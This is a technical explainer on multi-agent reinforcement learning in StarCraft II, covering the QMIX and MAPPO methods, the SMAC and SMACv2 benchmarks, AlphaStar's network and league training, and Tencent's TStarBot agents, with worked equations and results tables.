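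Suppose marine 1 values attacking at 3 and retreating at 1, while marine 2 values attacking at 2 and retreating at 4. If the mixing network computes $Q_{tot} = 0.5\,Q_1 + 2\,Q_2$, the best joint action is for marine 1 to attack and marine 2 to retreat, for a value of 9.5. Each marine would choose the same action from its own values alone. If $Q_1$ had a weight of −0.5, the team would do better with marine 1 retreating, although marine 1 would still prefer to attack. Monotonicity rules out negative weights, so the marines' individual choices always form the best joint action according to $Q_{tot}$. They can therefore act without the mixing network after training.

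The condition also rules out some kinds of teamwork. Suppose two marines gain 8 points if both attack, get 0 if both retreat, and lose 12 if only one attacks. Marine 1 should then attack only if marine 2 does. No monotonic mixture of individual values can represent this, because raising marine 1's value for attacking cannot lower the team's value, whatever marine 2 does. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge later work showing that this restriction can keep QMIX from learning the best policy.

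Samvelyan and colleagues compared QMIX with IQL and with value decomposition networks (VDN), which add up the agents' individual values. They also tested a hand-written script that makes the whole team attack the closest enemy. The table shows win rates, which for the learning methods are medians across training runs.

| Map | IQL | VDN | QMIX | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
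| 2s3z | 75% | 97% | 99% | 90% |
| 3s5z | 10% | 84% | 97% | 42% |
| 1c3s5z | 21% | 91% | 97% | 81% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 34% | 97% | 97% | 12% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 7% | 21% | 58% | 0% |
| bane_vs_bane | 99% | 94% | 85% | 43% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 49% | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 45% | 91% | 87% | 0% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 0% | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| MMM2 | 0% | 1% | 69% | 0% |
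| corridor | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

QMIX had its clearest advantage on 27m_vs_30m and on MMM2, which mixes marines, tougher marauders and a healing aircraft. But the methods that learn as a team struggled on bane_vs_bane, where two teams of 24 Zerg units fight each other. IQL, which trains each unit independently, easily found a winning strategy there.

### Multi-agent PPO

Multi-agent proximal policy optimization (MAPPO) applies the actor-critic approach to a team. Each agent has a policy that uses only its own history, and a joint critic helps during training. As Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SMAC-Hard*, set out, each policy update maximises the same clipped objective as ordinary PPO:

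$$J(\theta) = \sum_t \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio of new to old probability, $A_t$ is the advantage, and $\epsilon$ sets the clipping range. The critic does not choose actions, so MAPPO does not need a monotonicity condition. MAPPO needs fresh battles after each round of updates, whereas QMIX reuses old ones, keeping the last 5,000 in the SMAC experiments.

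A variant called IPPO gives each agent its own critic without the central view. It performs almost as well as MAPPO on many tests, so it is unclear how much SMAC depends on information that individual agents lack.

### Winning without looking

By 2022, researchers were reporting near-perfect win rates on most SMAC maps. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) suspected that the maps were too predictable. The same units start in the same places every time, so agents might be learning a fixed sequence of moves instead of how to respond to a battle.

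Ellis and colleagues tested this with "open-loop" agents, which received only their own number and the current time step and could not see enemies, teammates or even their own health. The training algorithm could still use the true state, as usual. The researchers trained these teams with MAPPO, then used QMIX on the maps that MAPPO had not completely solved.

On 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane, the open-loop MAPPO teams did as well as teams with normal observations. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, they did much worse than normal teams but still won often. On 2c_vs_64zg, open-loop MAPPO learned nothing, while open-loop QMIX did well. The only maps on which neither method learned a good open-loop policy were 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

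In 2019, QMIX had won 3 percent of its battles or fewer on the first three of those maps. Of the eleven maps where it did better, the open-loop agents failed only on 5m_vs_6m. A high win rate on the other ten is therefore weak evidence that the original QMIX agents used their observations. They may still have used them, so the open-loop results do not prove that they memorised their moves.

In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues studied what trained QMIX teams had learned. They hid all the information about the battle and trained a network to predict $Q_{tot}$, the team's value estimate, from the time step alone. The network's typical error was 5 to 10 percent of the average value for most of a battle and peaked at about 15 percent. The error was at most 7 percentage points higher than when nothing was hidden. The battles unfolded so similarly that the network could infer most of what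 $Q_{tot}$ depended on from the time step.

Limited sight also made less difference than it seems to. Both armies start close together, and units see farther than they can shoot, so an agent can walk up to the nearest enemy and attack without information from a teammate.

### Randomised battles: SMACv2

SMACv2 randomises unit types and start positions before every episode. It draws each unit's type from three types of one race, with fixed probabilities. In "reflect" battles, the allied units appear at random on one side and the enemies mirror their positions on the other. In "surround" battles, the allied units start in the middle with enemies along the four diagonals. Units also get their true sight and attack ranges from StarCraft II, with a minimum attack range of 2.

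Each race has battles of 5 against 5, 10 against 10, 20 against 20, 10 against 11 and 20 against 23. Ellis and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps with three random seeds. The open-loop agents failed to learn a good policy on any map. Teams with normal observations reached roughly even win rates when the armies were the same size, but very low ones when outnumbered, especially at 20 against 23. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, although MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped. MAPPO and IPPO performed nearly identically, so the central view brought little benefit here either.

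Ellis and colleagues added a harder version, the extended partial observability challenge, to make teammates' information matter. Six agents face five enemies, and in the recommended setting only the first agent to spot an enemy can ever see it. The others must work out where the enemy is from that agent's behaviour. The challenge removes the list of available attacks because it would have revealed the enemy's location, as it did in the early Two-Bridge trials. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the maps when every agent could see every enemy in range, but struggled to reach even modest win rates when only the first agent to spot an enemy could see it.

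### Faster battles and less predictable enemies

SMACv2 still runs on the StarCraft II engine, which is slow, uses a lot of memory and cannot run on a graphics processor. *JaxMARL* (2023) introduced SMAX, which recreates SMAC-style battles in JAX, a library for fast numerical computing that can use graphics processors. SMAX represents units as discs on a flat surface. It lets researchers define their own unit types and supports self-play, which would take a lot of engineering in SMAC.

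SMAX is faster than SMAC, but their results are not directly comparable because SMAX calculates rewards differently and has simpler physics. This is true even for maps with the same name, such as 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

Deng and colleagues focused on a weakness that SMACv2 had left in place: the enemy always fights the same way. Their benchmark, SMAC-HARD, lets researchers write new enemy scripts, switch between them at random, or have a second learning team play the enemy. It also includes a "black-box" test, in which agents face scripts they never met in training. Deng and colleagues report that edited and mixed opponents were substantially harder for established methods, and that what agents had learned transferred poorly to unfamiliar ones. (A harsher test still is an opponent that someone trains to exploit one particular team.)

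*SLICR* (2026) takes this further by training enemy teams and then freezing them as a pool of opponents. It separates the strategies that agents see in training from those they meet only in testing. Its opponents also include the built-in AI at levels 8, 9 and 10. If the built-in AI's units still follow only a command in the map file, as *SMAClite* found for standard SMAC, the three levels would effectively be the same opponent.

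### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Standard methods now win almost all of the simpler battles. Bai and colleagues used SMAC's interface to test them on six maps of their own, with four or eight marines on each side. MAPPO won all its test battles, and QMIX won between 95 and 100 percent depending on the map. Even IQL won at least 95 percent. These maps have equal armies of a single unit type, so we can infer little from the results about outnumbered teams or mixed armies.

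It is hard to give one figure for the state of the art on the newer benchmarks because researchers choose different maps, opponents and measures. *MARPO* (2025) uses a selection of SMAC-HARD maps alongside the original SMAC. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three SMAC-HARD maps with mixed opponents. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) uses four SMAX battles, and *SLICR* plots the number of enemies eliminated instead of the win rate. *HLSMAC* (2025) adds another benchmark, aimed at higher-level strategy. Even results on the same SMAC map may not be comparable because, according to the project's code page, WhiRL's *SMAC*, performance can differ between versions of StarCraft II.

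A near-perfect win rate can also hide large differences in how well a team fights. On one of Bai and colleagues' four-against-four maps, all seven methods won at least 99 percent of their test battles, but their average final scores ranged from 27 for VDN to 78 for the researchers' own method, with QMIX at 44 and MAPPO at 65. If the final score follows the same rules as their reward, most of this gap comes from damage and deaths among the agents' own marines, because every winning team has destroyed the whole enemy army.

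## How did AlphaStar learn to play?

AlphaStar first imitated recorded human games and then played against other versions of itself for 44 days, after which it reached Grandmaster level on the online ladder. It played under limits on how fast it could act and how much of the map it could view in detail. Vinyals and colleagues (2019) trained a separate network of the same design for each of the three races.

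The network computes a policy with one unusual input:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, z), \qquad s_t = (o_{1:t},\, a_{1:t-1})$$

The history $s_t$ contains every observation $o$ and action $a$ so far. The extra input $z$ summarizes one human player's strategy in one recorded game, including the order in which the player constructed buildings.

### One decision, from observation to order

Suppose a Terran agent sees enemy units near its second base and is about to send marines against them. Its network receives a list of all visible units and buildings, a stack of map layers, and numbers such as its mineral count. A separate encoder condenses each kind of input into a form the rest of the network can use. *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II* (Yekun, 2019) describes the sizes of these parts in detail.

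The unit encoder is a transformer, which here compares units with one another instead of looking back over time. For each unit $i$ it computes three short lists of numbers: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then combines them:

$$h_i = \sum_j \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j$$

The product $q_i \cdot k_j$ measures how much unit $j$ matters to unit $i$, and $d$ is the length of a query. The softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. A marine's new description $h_i$ can therefore reflect the enemy in front of it and the teammates beside it. After further processing, the encoder outputs 256 numbers for each unit and another 256 for the whole list.

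The map encoder starts from a 128 by 128 grid with layers for visibility, ownership and where the agent can build. The network adds units to this grid through "scatter connections", which write a 32-number summary of each unit into the square where it stands. Convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, then shrink the grid to 16 by 16 and finally to 256 numbers.

The outputs of all the encoders go into the recurrent core, an LSTM with three layers of 384 units each, which serves as the agent's memory.

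From there the network fills in the order one part at a time:

| Output | What it decides | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Action type | What to do | Attack |
| Delay | When to observe and act again | In about 0.4 seconds |
| Queued | Whether the order waits for earlier ones to finish | No |
| Selected units | Who carries it out | Five marines |
| Target | An enemy unit or a point on the map | The closest enemy |

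The agent adds each choice to a running summary of 1,024 numbers, which it uses to produce the later outputs. The delay averages 370 milliseconds but can last several seconds, so the agent may react late to unexpected events during that time.

The action type determines whether the target is a unit or a place. To choose a place, the network doubles the width and height of its 16 by 16 map four times, to 256 by 256 points. It also reuses stored results from the map encoder to restore detail lost in shrinking the map.

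### Selecting units by pointing

The number of units changes throughout a match, so a fixed set of outputs, one for each unit, wouldn't work. There are also too many possible groups to list. With 20 units, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways to choose which ones attack.

A pointer network gets around both problems by scoring whatever units happen to exist and picking them one by one. It gives each unit a key $k_i$ of 32 numbers. A small LSTM produces a query $q$, which depends on the action type and on the choices so far. The probability of picking unit $i$ is

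$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \tau)}$$

where the sum includes only units that the network may select. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the choice favors the highest score, and AlphaStar uses 0.8 here. If three marines score 2, 1 and −1, their probabilities are about 76, 22 and 2 percent. At a temperature of 1 they would be about 71, 26 and 4 percent.

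After each pick, the network adds the chosen unit's key to the running summary and computes a new query. It can select up to 64 units this way. If it has just picked a marine on the left flank, the new query can favor nearby marines.

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much these parts contributed in agents trained only to imitate humans. Their baseline network won no games against the "elite" level of the built-in AI. They then added the parts one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. The delay output raised the win rate to 7 percent, the pointer network to 36, the transformer to 71 and the scatter connections to 87. The gain from each part may therefore depend on the order in which the parts were added.

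The team chose the network's design based on how well it imitated human players, because measuring this takes much less computation than a full round of self-play. The complete network has 139 million weights, but the agent needs only 55 million of them during a match. The critic, for example, is used only in training.

### Imitating recorded games

The first stage used 971,000 recorded games by players with an MMR above 3,500. At each step the network receives what the human player could observe and gives a probability for every part of the order. Training then reduces the loss

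$$L = -\sum_{l} \log \pi_\theta(a^l \mid a^{<l}, s, z)$$

where $a^l$ is what the human chose for part $l$ of the order. The loss falls as the network gives the human's choices higher probability. If it gave "attack" a probability of 25 percent and the player attacked, the action type adds 1.39 to the loss. At 50 percent it would add only 0.69.

The input $z$ describes the plan the player was following. It contains the first 20 buildings and units the player made, and a record of which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during the game. The same early position could lead to a ground attack in one recording and to an air force in another. Given $z$, the network can learn to carry out either plan instead of spreading its probability over both. The team blanked out $z$ in 10 percent of cases so that the network would also learn to play without a given plan, as it later did against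 people.

DeepMind then trained the agent further on 16,000 games won by players above 6,200 MMR, which raised its win rate against the elite built-in AI from 87 to 96 percent in Protoss-versus-Protoss games. Imitation alone placed the agents above 84 percent of human players.

### Updating a policy from old games

Reinforcement learning started from these imitation agents, and their main reward was the undiscounted match result. The machines that played the matches sent their recordings section by section to a central learner, which used each recording twice to update the network. The playing machines fetched the new weights every 10 seconds.

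The recordings therefore came from a slightly older policy $\pi_{\theta'}$ than the one in training. AlphaStar corrects for the difference with a clipped importance ratio:

$$\rho_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, z)}{\pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid s_t, z)},\ 1\right)$$

This ratio gives less weight to actions that the current policy is less likely to take than the old one was. If the old policy attacked with a probability of 60 percent and the current one would do so with a probability of 30 percent, the attack gets half weight. If the current policy is more likely to attack, the attack gets full weight, because the weight is capped at 1.

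V-trace, a method from an earlier DeepMind system called IMPALA, uses such ratios to estimate how well the game would have gone under the current policy. With all ratios clipped at 1 and no discount, it works backwards through the recording:

$$v_t = V(s_t, z) + \rho_t\big(r_t + v_{t+1} - V(s_t, z)\big)$$

$V$ is the critic's estimate and $r_t$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. If $\rho_t$ is 1, the estimate passes on everything that happened afterwards. If it is close to 0, the estimate falls back on the critic, because the current policy would probably have done something else. The policy then changes in the direction

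$$\rho_t\big(r_t + v_{t+1} - V(s_t, z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, z)$$

The last factor is the change in the weights that makes action $a_t$ more likely. The term in brackets is the advantage, as in ordinary actor-critic training.

In a game with so many possible actions, this correction can make it harder to learn from later results. The ratios multiply from step to step, so at 0.8 per step only about 1 percent of a later result remains after 20 steps. Many of the differences behind these ratios are harmless, because distinct orders, such as moves to two neighboring points, can have nearly the same effect. Vinyals and colleagues reduced the problem by treating the action type, the delay and the remaining parts of the order as independent and updating them separately. If each of the three had a ratio of 0.9, the whole order would have a ratio of 0.73, but each separate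 update uses 0.9.

For the critic they dropped the correction altogether and used temporal difference learning, or TD($\lambda$). Without a discount, its target is

$$G^\lambda_t = r_t + (1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+1}, z) + \lambda\, G^\lambda_{t+1}$$

The critic's training target blends its estimate for the next step with what the recording shows about later steps. Suppose the critic values the next position at 0.2, the agent went on to win for a return of 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. With no reward at this step, the target is (1 − 0.8) × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.84. Training reduces the squared difference between the target and the critic's estimate. Leaving out the correction for the older policy biases the critic somewhat toward that policy, but its estimates vary less.

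### Crediting good moves in lost games

A player can make 1,000 good decisions and lose through one mistake. An update based on the final result would discourage all of them. AlphaStar adds an upgoing policy update (UPGO), which moves the policy in the direction

$$\rho_t\big(G^U_t - V(s_t, z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, z)$$

The upgoing return $G^U_t$ follows the recording only while it goes at least as well as the critic expected:

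$$G^U_t = \begin{cases} r_t + G^U_{t+1} & \text{if } Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}, z) \geq V(s_{t+1}, z) \\ r_t + V(s_{t+1}, z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$Q$ estimates the value of a particular action. There are too many possible actions to learn $Q$ for each one, so the agent calculates it as the reward plus the value of the next state: $Q(s_t, a_t, z) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}, z)$.

In a short game that the agent loses, the critic might value the successive positions at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and −0.4. The first two actions improved the position, and the third was a blunder.

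| Action | Position before | Final result minus estimate | Upgoing return | Upgoing return minus estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | −1.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Second | 0.3 | −1.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Third (blunder) | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

The final result counts against all three actions. UPGO stops following the recording just before the blunder and uses the critic's estimate of 0.5 instead, which makes the first two actions more likely and the third less likely. The method depends on the critic being right about where things went wrong. It is also optimistic by design, because it assumes the agent could have avoided later mistakes.

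Vinyals and colleagues tested the three methods by training agents against a fixed group of ten opponents. With V-trace alone, the average win rate was 49 percent. Adding TD($\lambda$) raised it to 73 percent, and then adding UPGO raised it to 82 percent.

Giving AlphaStar's critic the opponent's observations as well as the player's own during training mattered even more. SMAC methods similarly let a central critic use the true state. When the team removed the opponent's observations, the win rate fell from 82 to 22 percent. This fits the earlier finding that networks with only one player's view predicted the winner poorly.

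### Keeping exploration near human play

An agent that first learns from human play can still lose most of what it learned, because further training favors the first strategies that win. AlphaStar counters this in two ways.

One method is to penalize the agent throughout reinforcement learning whenever its action probabilities differ from those of the imitation agent. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The agent can still deviate from human habits when this wins games, but the penalty discourages deviation that doesn't help it win.

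The other is the summary $z$. Before a training game, a main agent (the kind that ends up playing people) receives a $z$ drawn at random from the human recordings. It can then follow that plan to earn pseudo-rewards, which are extra rewards besides the match result. The reward for the build order depends on the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. If the human built a supply depot, barracks, refinery and factory, and the agent skips the refinery, the distance is 1. The reward for the rest of $z$ depends on the Hamming distance, the number of entries that differ. A plan with marines and tanks differs in one entry from a game with only marines.

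An agent that draws a plan with early aircraft thus has a reason to build them even while it still loses with them, and repeated practice shows whether the plan can work. Each kind of pseudo-reward is active only 25 percent of the time, so the agent can also depart from the plan. According to *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a later attempt at league training, only AlphaStar's main agents use $z$.

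Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of human data by running a smaller version of the training on one map, with only Protoss and at most 10 billion steps. They rated the agents against a fixed set of test opponents, on a scale where a program that takes no actions has a rating of zero. The table includes the built-in AI for comparison.

| Agent | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
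| Built-in AI, very easy | 418 |
| Built-in AI, elite | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation agent | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and $z$ | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent ended up weaker than the very easy built-in AI. Starting from human play made it much stronger, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points. Penalizing the agent for moving away from its starting policy added another 380. So AlphaStar's progress beyond imitation depended heavily on continued guidance from human play, at least within 10 billion steps. A much longer run without human data might have done better, but the team didn't report one.

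Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* that using so much human data is a weakness, because it makes an agent more likely to copy people than to explore new strategies. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional player quoted in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), had the opposite impression and called AlphaStar's play "unimaginably unusual", though he also advised the team and so is not an independent judge. The two views are partly compatible, because the pseudo-rewards concern what an agent builds and leave it free to find its own way of fighting. The mix of units also changed during training.

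In the same small setup, doubling the number of actions the agent could take per minute unexpectedly lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,411. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents may have focused on micromanagement at the expense of varied strategies.

### Why self-play goes in circles

The agent learns a range of strategies from human data, but its opponents determine which ones it keeps. DeepMind illustrates this with three Protoss units: Stalkers, Immortals and Void Rays. Suppose Immortals beat Stalkers, Void Rays beat Immortals, and Stalkers beat Void Rays, each in 90 percent of games. When both armies use the same unit, each wins half the time.

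An agent that builds Stalkers and plays only against its latest copy wins 50 percent of its games. It would win 90 percent by switching to Immortals, so training pushes it to switch. Once the copy also builds Immortals, the best counter is Void Rays, and after that it is Stalkers again. The agent returns to its original strategy after raising its win rate from 50 to 90 percent three times.

If the agent instead plays against an even mixture of all three armies, Stalkers win 90 percent of games against Void Rays, 50 percent against other Stalkers and 10 percent against Immortals, which averages 50 percent. Immortals and Void Rays have the same average, so the agent gains nothing by cycling between armies.

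In fictitious self-play, an agent spends much of its practice on opponents it already beats. DeepMind found that the method wasn't enough to produce strong agents in StarCraft II.

### Choosing harder opponents

Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) keeps all past versions available but chooses among them according to how well the agent does against each. Agent $A$ meets frozen opponent $B$ from a group $\mathcal{C}$ with probability

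$$P(B) = \frac{f\big(\mathbb{P}[A \text{ beats } B]\big)}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f\big(\mathbb{P}[A \text{ beats } C]\big)}$$

The function $f$ turns a win rate into a weight, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. AlphaStar normally uses $f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p$, which favors opponents that the agent rarely beats. A larger $p$ strengthens this preference. The 2019 paper doesn't state the value of $p$, but Liu and colleagues and DI-engine both use 2 for their versions of the main agent.

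Suppose the agent beats opponent X in 90 percent of games, Y in 50 percent and Z in 20 percent. With $p = 2$, the weights are

$$(1-0.9)^2 = 0.01, \qquad (1-0.5)^2 = 0.25, \qquad (1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$$

They add up to 0.90, so the agent meets Z in 0.64 / 0.90 = 71 percent of its games. The table compares this with other choices of $f$.

| Opponent | Agent's win rate | Even mixture | $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p = 1$ | $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p = 2$ | $f_{\text{var}}$ |
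|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| Y | 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| Z | 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

The last column uses $f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$, which favors opponents near the agent's own level. AlphaStar uses it for struggling agents, because an agent that loses every game also learns little.

The weighting matters most for rare but effective counter-strategies. Suppose an agent has 100 past opponents and beats 99 of them in 90 percent of games, but the last in only 10 percent. If opponents are sampled evenly, the last one gets 1 percent of the games, and the agent's average win rate is about 89 percent even if it never learns to beat that opponent. With $f_{\text{hard}}$ and $p = 2$, that opponent gets 45 percent of the games, so the agent has to work on its worst matchup.

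In the small setup, PFSP alone reached an Elo rating of 1,273, between the ratings for fictitious and plain self-play. An equal mix of self-play and PFSP reached 1,540, only 21 points above plain self-play, but led to far less forgetting. The agent's lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 71 percent, 25 percentage points higher than with plain self-play.

### The league

PFSP can only draw on strategies that some agent has already played, so the league also includes agents that look for weaknesses in other agents. DeepMind compares them to a player's training partners, who try to expose a friend's mistakes rather than beat every opponent.

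All the agents start from imitation agents, and at intervals each adds a frozen copy of itself, called a player, to the league. There are three kinds:

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | One per race | One per race | Two per race |
| Purpose | Beat everyone | Find weaknesses in the current main agents | Find strategies that nobody in the league can beat |
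| Opponents | 35% self-play; 50% PFSP against all past players; 15% PFSP against past main exploiters and old main players they can no longer beat | Current main agents, or past versions of them if these are too strong | PFSP against all past players |
| Adds a frozen copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
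| Return to the imitation agent | Never | After every copy | 25% chance after every copy |

A main exploiter that has just been reset may lose almost every game against the current main agents. If its chance of winning is below 20 percent, it plays half its games against their earlier versions, which it selects with $f_{\text{var}}$. Resetting the exploiters keeps their strategies varied. An exploiter may find an early rush that beats the main agents but would fail against most other opponents. The rush is still useful because the exploiter's frozen copy stays in the league, so the main agents have to learn to stop the rush.

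In the small setup, main agents alone reached 1,540 Elo. Adding main exploiters raised their rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also measured how hard the leagues as a whole were to exploit by having two leagues play each other, with each choosing its agents in the proportions of a Nash equilibrium. The score rose from 6 percent for main agents alone to 35 percent with main exploiters and 62 percent with both kinds of exploiter.

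Two features of the test probably contributed to these gains. Adding exploiters means training more agents, and the paper doesn't say that the smaller leagues got extra computing to compensate. The test opponents for the Elo ratings also included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, which may have favored main agents that had trained against similar exploiters.

Results from the full league show more directly that the main agents avoided going in circles. The team counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among the league's Protoss players, in which each of three players beat the next in at least 70 percent of games. About 3 million cycles involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 involved main agents alone. The newest main agents consistently beat the older ones. Main exploiters did worse as training went on, while main agents did better against 17 separate strategies trained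 without exploiters, including early air attacks. All these opponents came from DeepMind's own training, so the results can't show whether a human who played the same agent repeatedly would find a weakness. Huang, Wu and colleagues later gave their exploiters specific goals, and report in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that this made them much better at finding weaknesses.

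### Hardware and training time

League training ran for 44 days. Each of the 12 agents used 32 third-generation TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, for a total of 384. Half of each agent's chips computed its actions in 16,000 simultaneous matches, and the other half updated its network. The matches ran on ordinary processors, roughly 150 per agent with 28 cores each, or about 50,000 cores for the whole league. Liu and colleagues give 128,000, which doesn't match DeepMind's figures.

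Each learner processed about 50,000 agent steps per second. At that rate, a main agent added a new copy of itself to the league about every 11 hours, and the league produced almost 900 players. Over 44 days, each learner would have processed about 190 billion steps. Steps were 370 milliseconds apart on average, so this equals about 2,200 years of play per agent, or half that if the rate counts each recording twice. Playing a match takes far less computing power than training, and each finished agent ran on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

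The small-scale experiments stopped at 10 billion steps, about a nineteenth of the full run, so they show what helped most early in training. That ranking could differ after 44 days. Vinyals and colleagues describe the three races as independent experiments, but all three trained in the same league, and the paper doesn't report a second full run to show how much the result depends on chance.

Other groups have had trouble repeating the method with less hardware. Liu and colleagues reduced the number of parallel matches from 16,000 to 512 and the core from three layers of 384 units to one of 128. They describe the final performance as "not ideal", and their version also lacked part of the code for $z$. The exploiters are especially compute-intensive because they have to catch up with the main agents again after every reset. When the TStarBot-X team kept AlphaStar's number of steps for the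 exploiters, a single training period took more than 10 days. With fewer steps, the exploiters were too weak to keep up with the main agent.

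## What have other agents achieved, and with how much computing?

Few groups can run 384 TPUs for 44 days. Most have looked for ways to build an agent with less computing, such as scripting part of the play, training one race on one map, speeding up the game or settling for a weaker opponent. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of these shortcuts a team took.

### TStarBots: learned strategy, scripted execution

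In 2018, the year before AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent beat every level of the built-in AI with a small network and many hand-written scripts. *TStarBots* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018) presented two agents that played Zerg against Zerg on a single map. TStarBot1 learned its strategy, while TStarBot2 followed written rules throughout.

TStarBot1 chooses from 165 scripted "macro actions". If the agent decides to build a Roach Warren, the script picks a random worker and a random valid place. Sun and colleagues argue that the timing of a building strongly affects the game, whereas the choice of worker or exact location usually matters little. The scripts also contain the game's technology tree, the rules about what a player needs before producing something else, so the agent doesn't have to learn by trial and error that Roaches require a Roach Warren.

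Of the 165 actions, 100 are attack orders from one zone of the map to another. In combat, a fixed rule makes each unit shoot at the closest enemy and run away when its health is low. Sun and colleagues kept only three of the attack orders for their experiments, which left 68 actions. TStarBot1 acts once every 32 game updates, so a match takes 300 to 1,200 decisions.

TStarBot1's only reward was the match result. With that reward, none of DeepMind's 2017 agents had won a game against the easiest built-in AI. TStarBot1 succeeded with standard learning methods and a simple network that had no memory and used no map layers. The scripts probably explain most of the improvement, although Sun and colleagues also trained their agent to play a different race and against a mixture of difficulty levels. The table shows win rates for TStarBot1 trained with PPO, TStarBot1 trained with a form of deep Q-learning,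 and an agent that picks macro actions at random. Ties count as half a win.

| Built-in AI | Random macro actions | TStarBot1, Q-learning | TStarBot1, PPO | TStarBot2, written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (very easy) | 13% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Level 5 (harder) | 0% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Level 7 (elite) | 0% | 97% | 90% | 99% |
| Level 9 (extra resources) | 0% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Level 10 (the hardest) | 0% | 72% | 81% | 90% |

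Training took one to two days and used a single GPU, plus 3,840 other processors on 80 machines to run 1,920 copies of the game. The PPO version needed about 7 million games to reach a 75 percent win rate against level 10.

Human players were much harder to beat. In informal tests against players from the Platinum and Diamond leagues, in the middle of the ladder, TStarBot1 won 2 of 11 games and TStarBot2 won 2 of 9. TStarBot1 preferred a Zergling rush, an early attack with cheap, fast units. Sun and colleagues report that TStarBot1 lost consistently once a human player figured this out.

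TStarBot2 had the better record against the built-in AI, but it had no defense against the same rush and always lost to it. Sun and colleagues suggest that TStarBot1 relied on one strategy because the built-in AI plays only a few strategies and because random exploration rarely reaches the advanced units. They propose self-play as a remedy.

### TStarBot-X: a league on 144 GPUs

Tencent's next agent, described in *TStarBot-X*, used AlphaStar's methods, including self-play. It chooses individual orders much as AlphaStar does, but again plays only Zerg against Zerg on one map. It trained for 57 days on 144 Nvidia V100 GPUs and 13,440 CPU cores. Its league generated new game data about 1/73 as fast as AlphaStar's.

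The team first copied AlphaStar's league on this hardware, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The agents kept improving, but within a few days the main agent settled on one of two early attacks. This happened in several repeated runs.

TStarBot-X's weak starting point was part of the problem. AlphaStar's imitation agent had reached the Diamond league, while TStarBot-X's imitation agent lost about half its games against Platinum players. TStarBot-X's exploiters therefore had to improve more after each reset, and unlike AlphaStar's, they could not catch up with the main agent.

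The first of the team's three changes gave the exploiters better starting points. The team trained an imitation agent on 309,571 recorded games. It then trained six copies of that agent further, each on games that featured a particular unit or strategy, such as flying Mutalisks or an attack with workers. Each copy became the starting point for an exploiter that specialized in that strategy.

Exploiters could also continue from an earlier exploiter instead of starting over. At each reset, the system looks for past exploiters that beat the current main agent in 20 to 50 percent of games, and the new exploiter continues from the one whose win rate is closest to 50 percent. If none qualifies, it starts again from its imitation agent.

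The second change taught the main agent some basic rules of the game. A player who sees enemy aircraft should prepare units that can shoot them down, but an agent may face this choice once in thousands of steps. The team wrote six such rules and added a penalty that applies only in the situations they cover:

$$L_{\text{rule}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{expert}}(\cdot \mid s)\ \|\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

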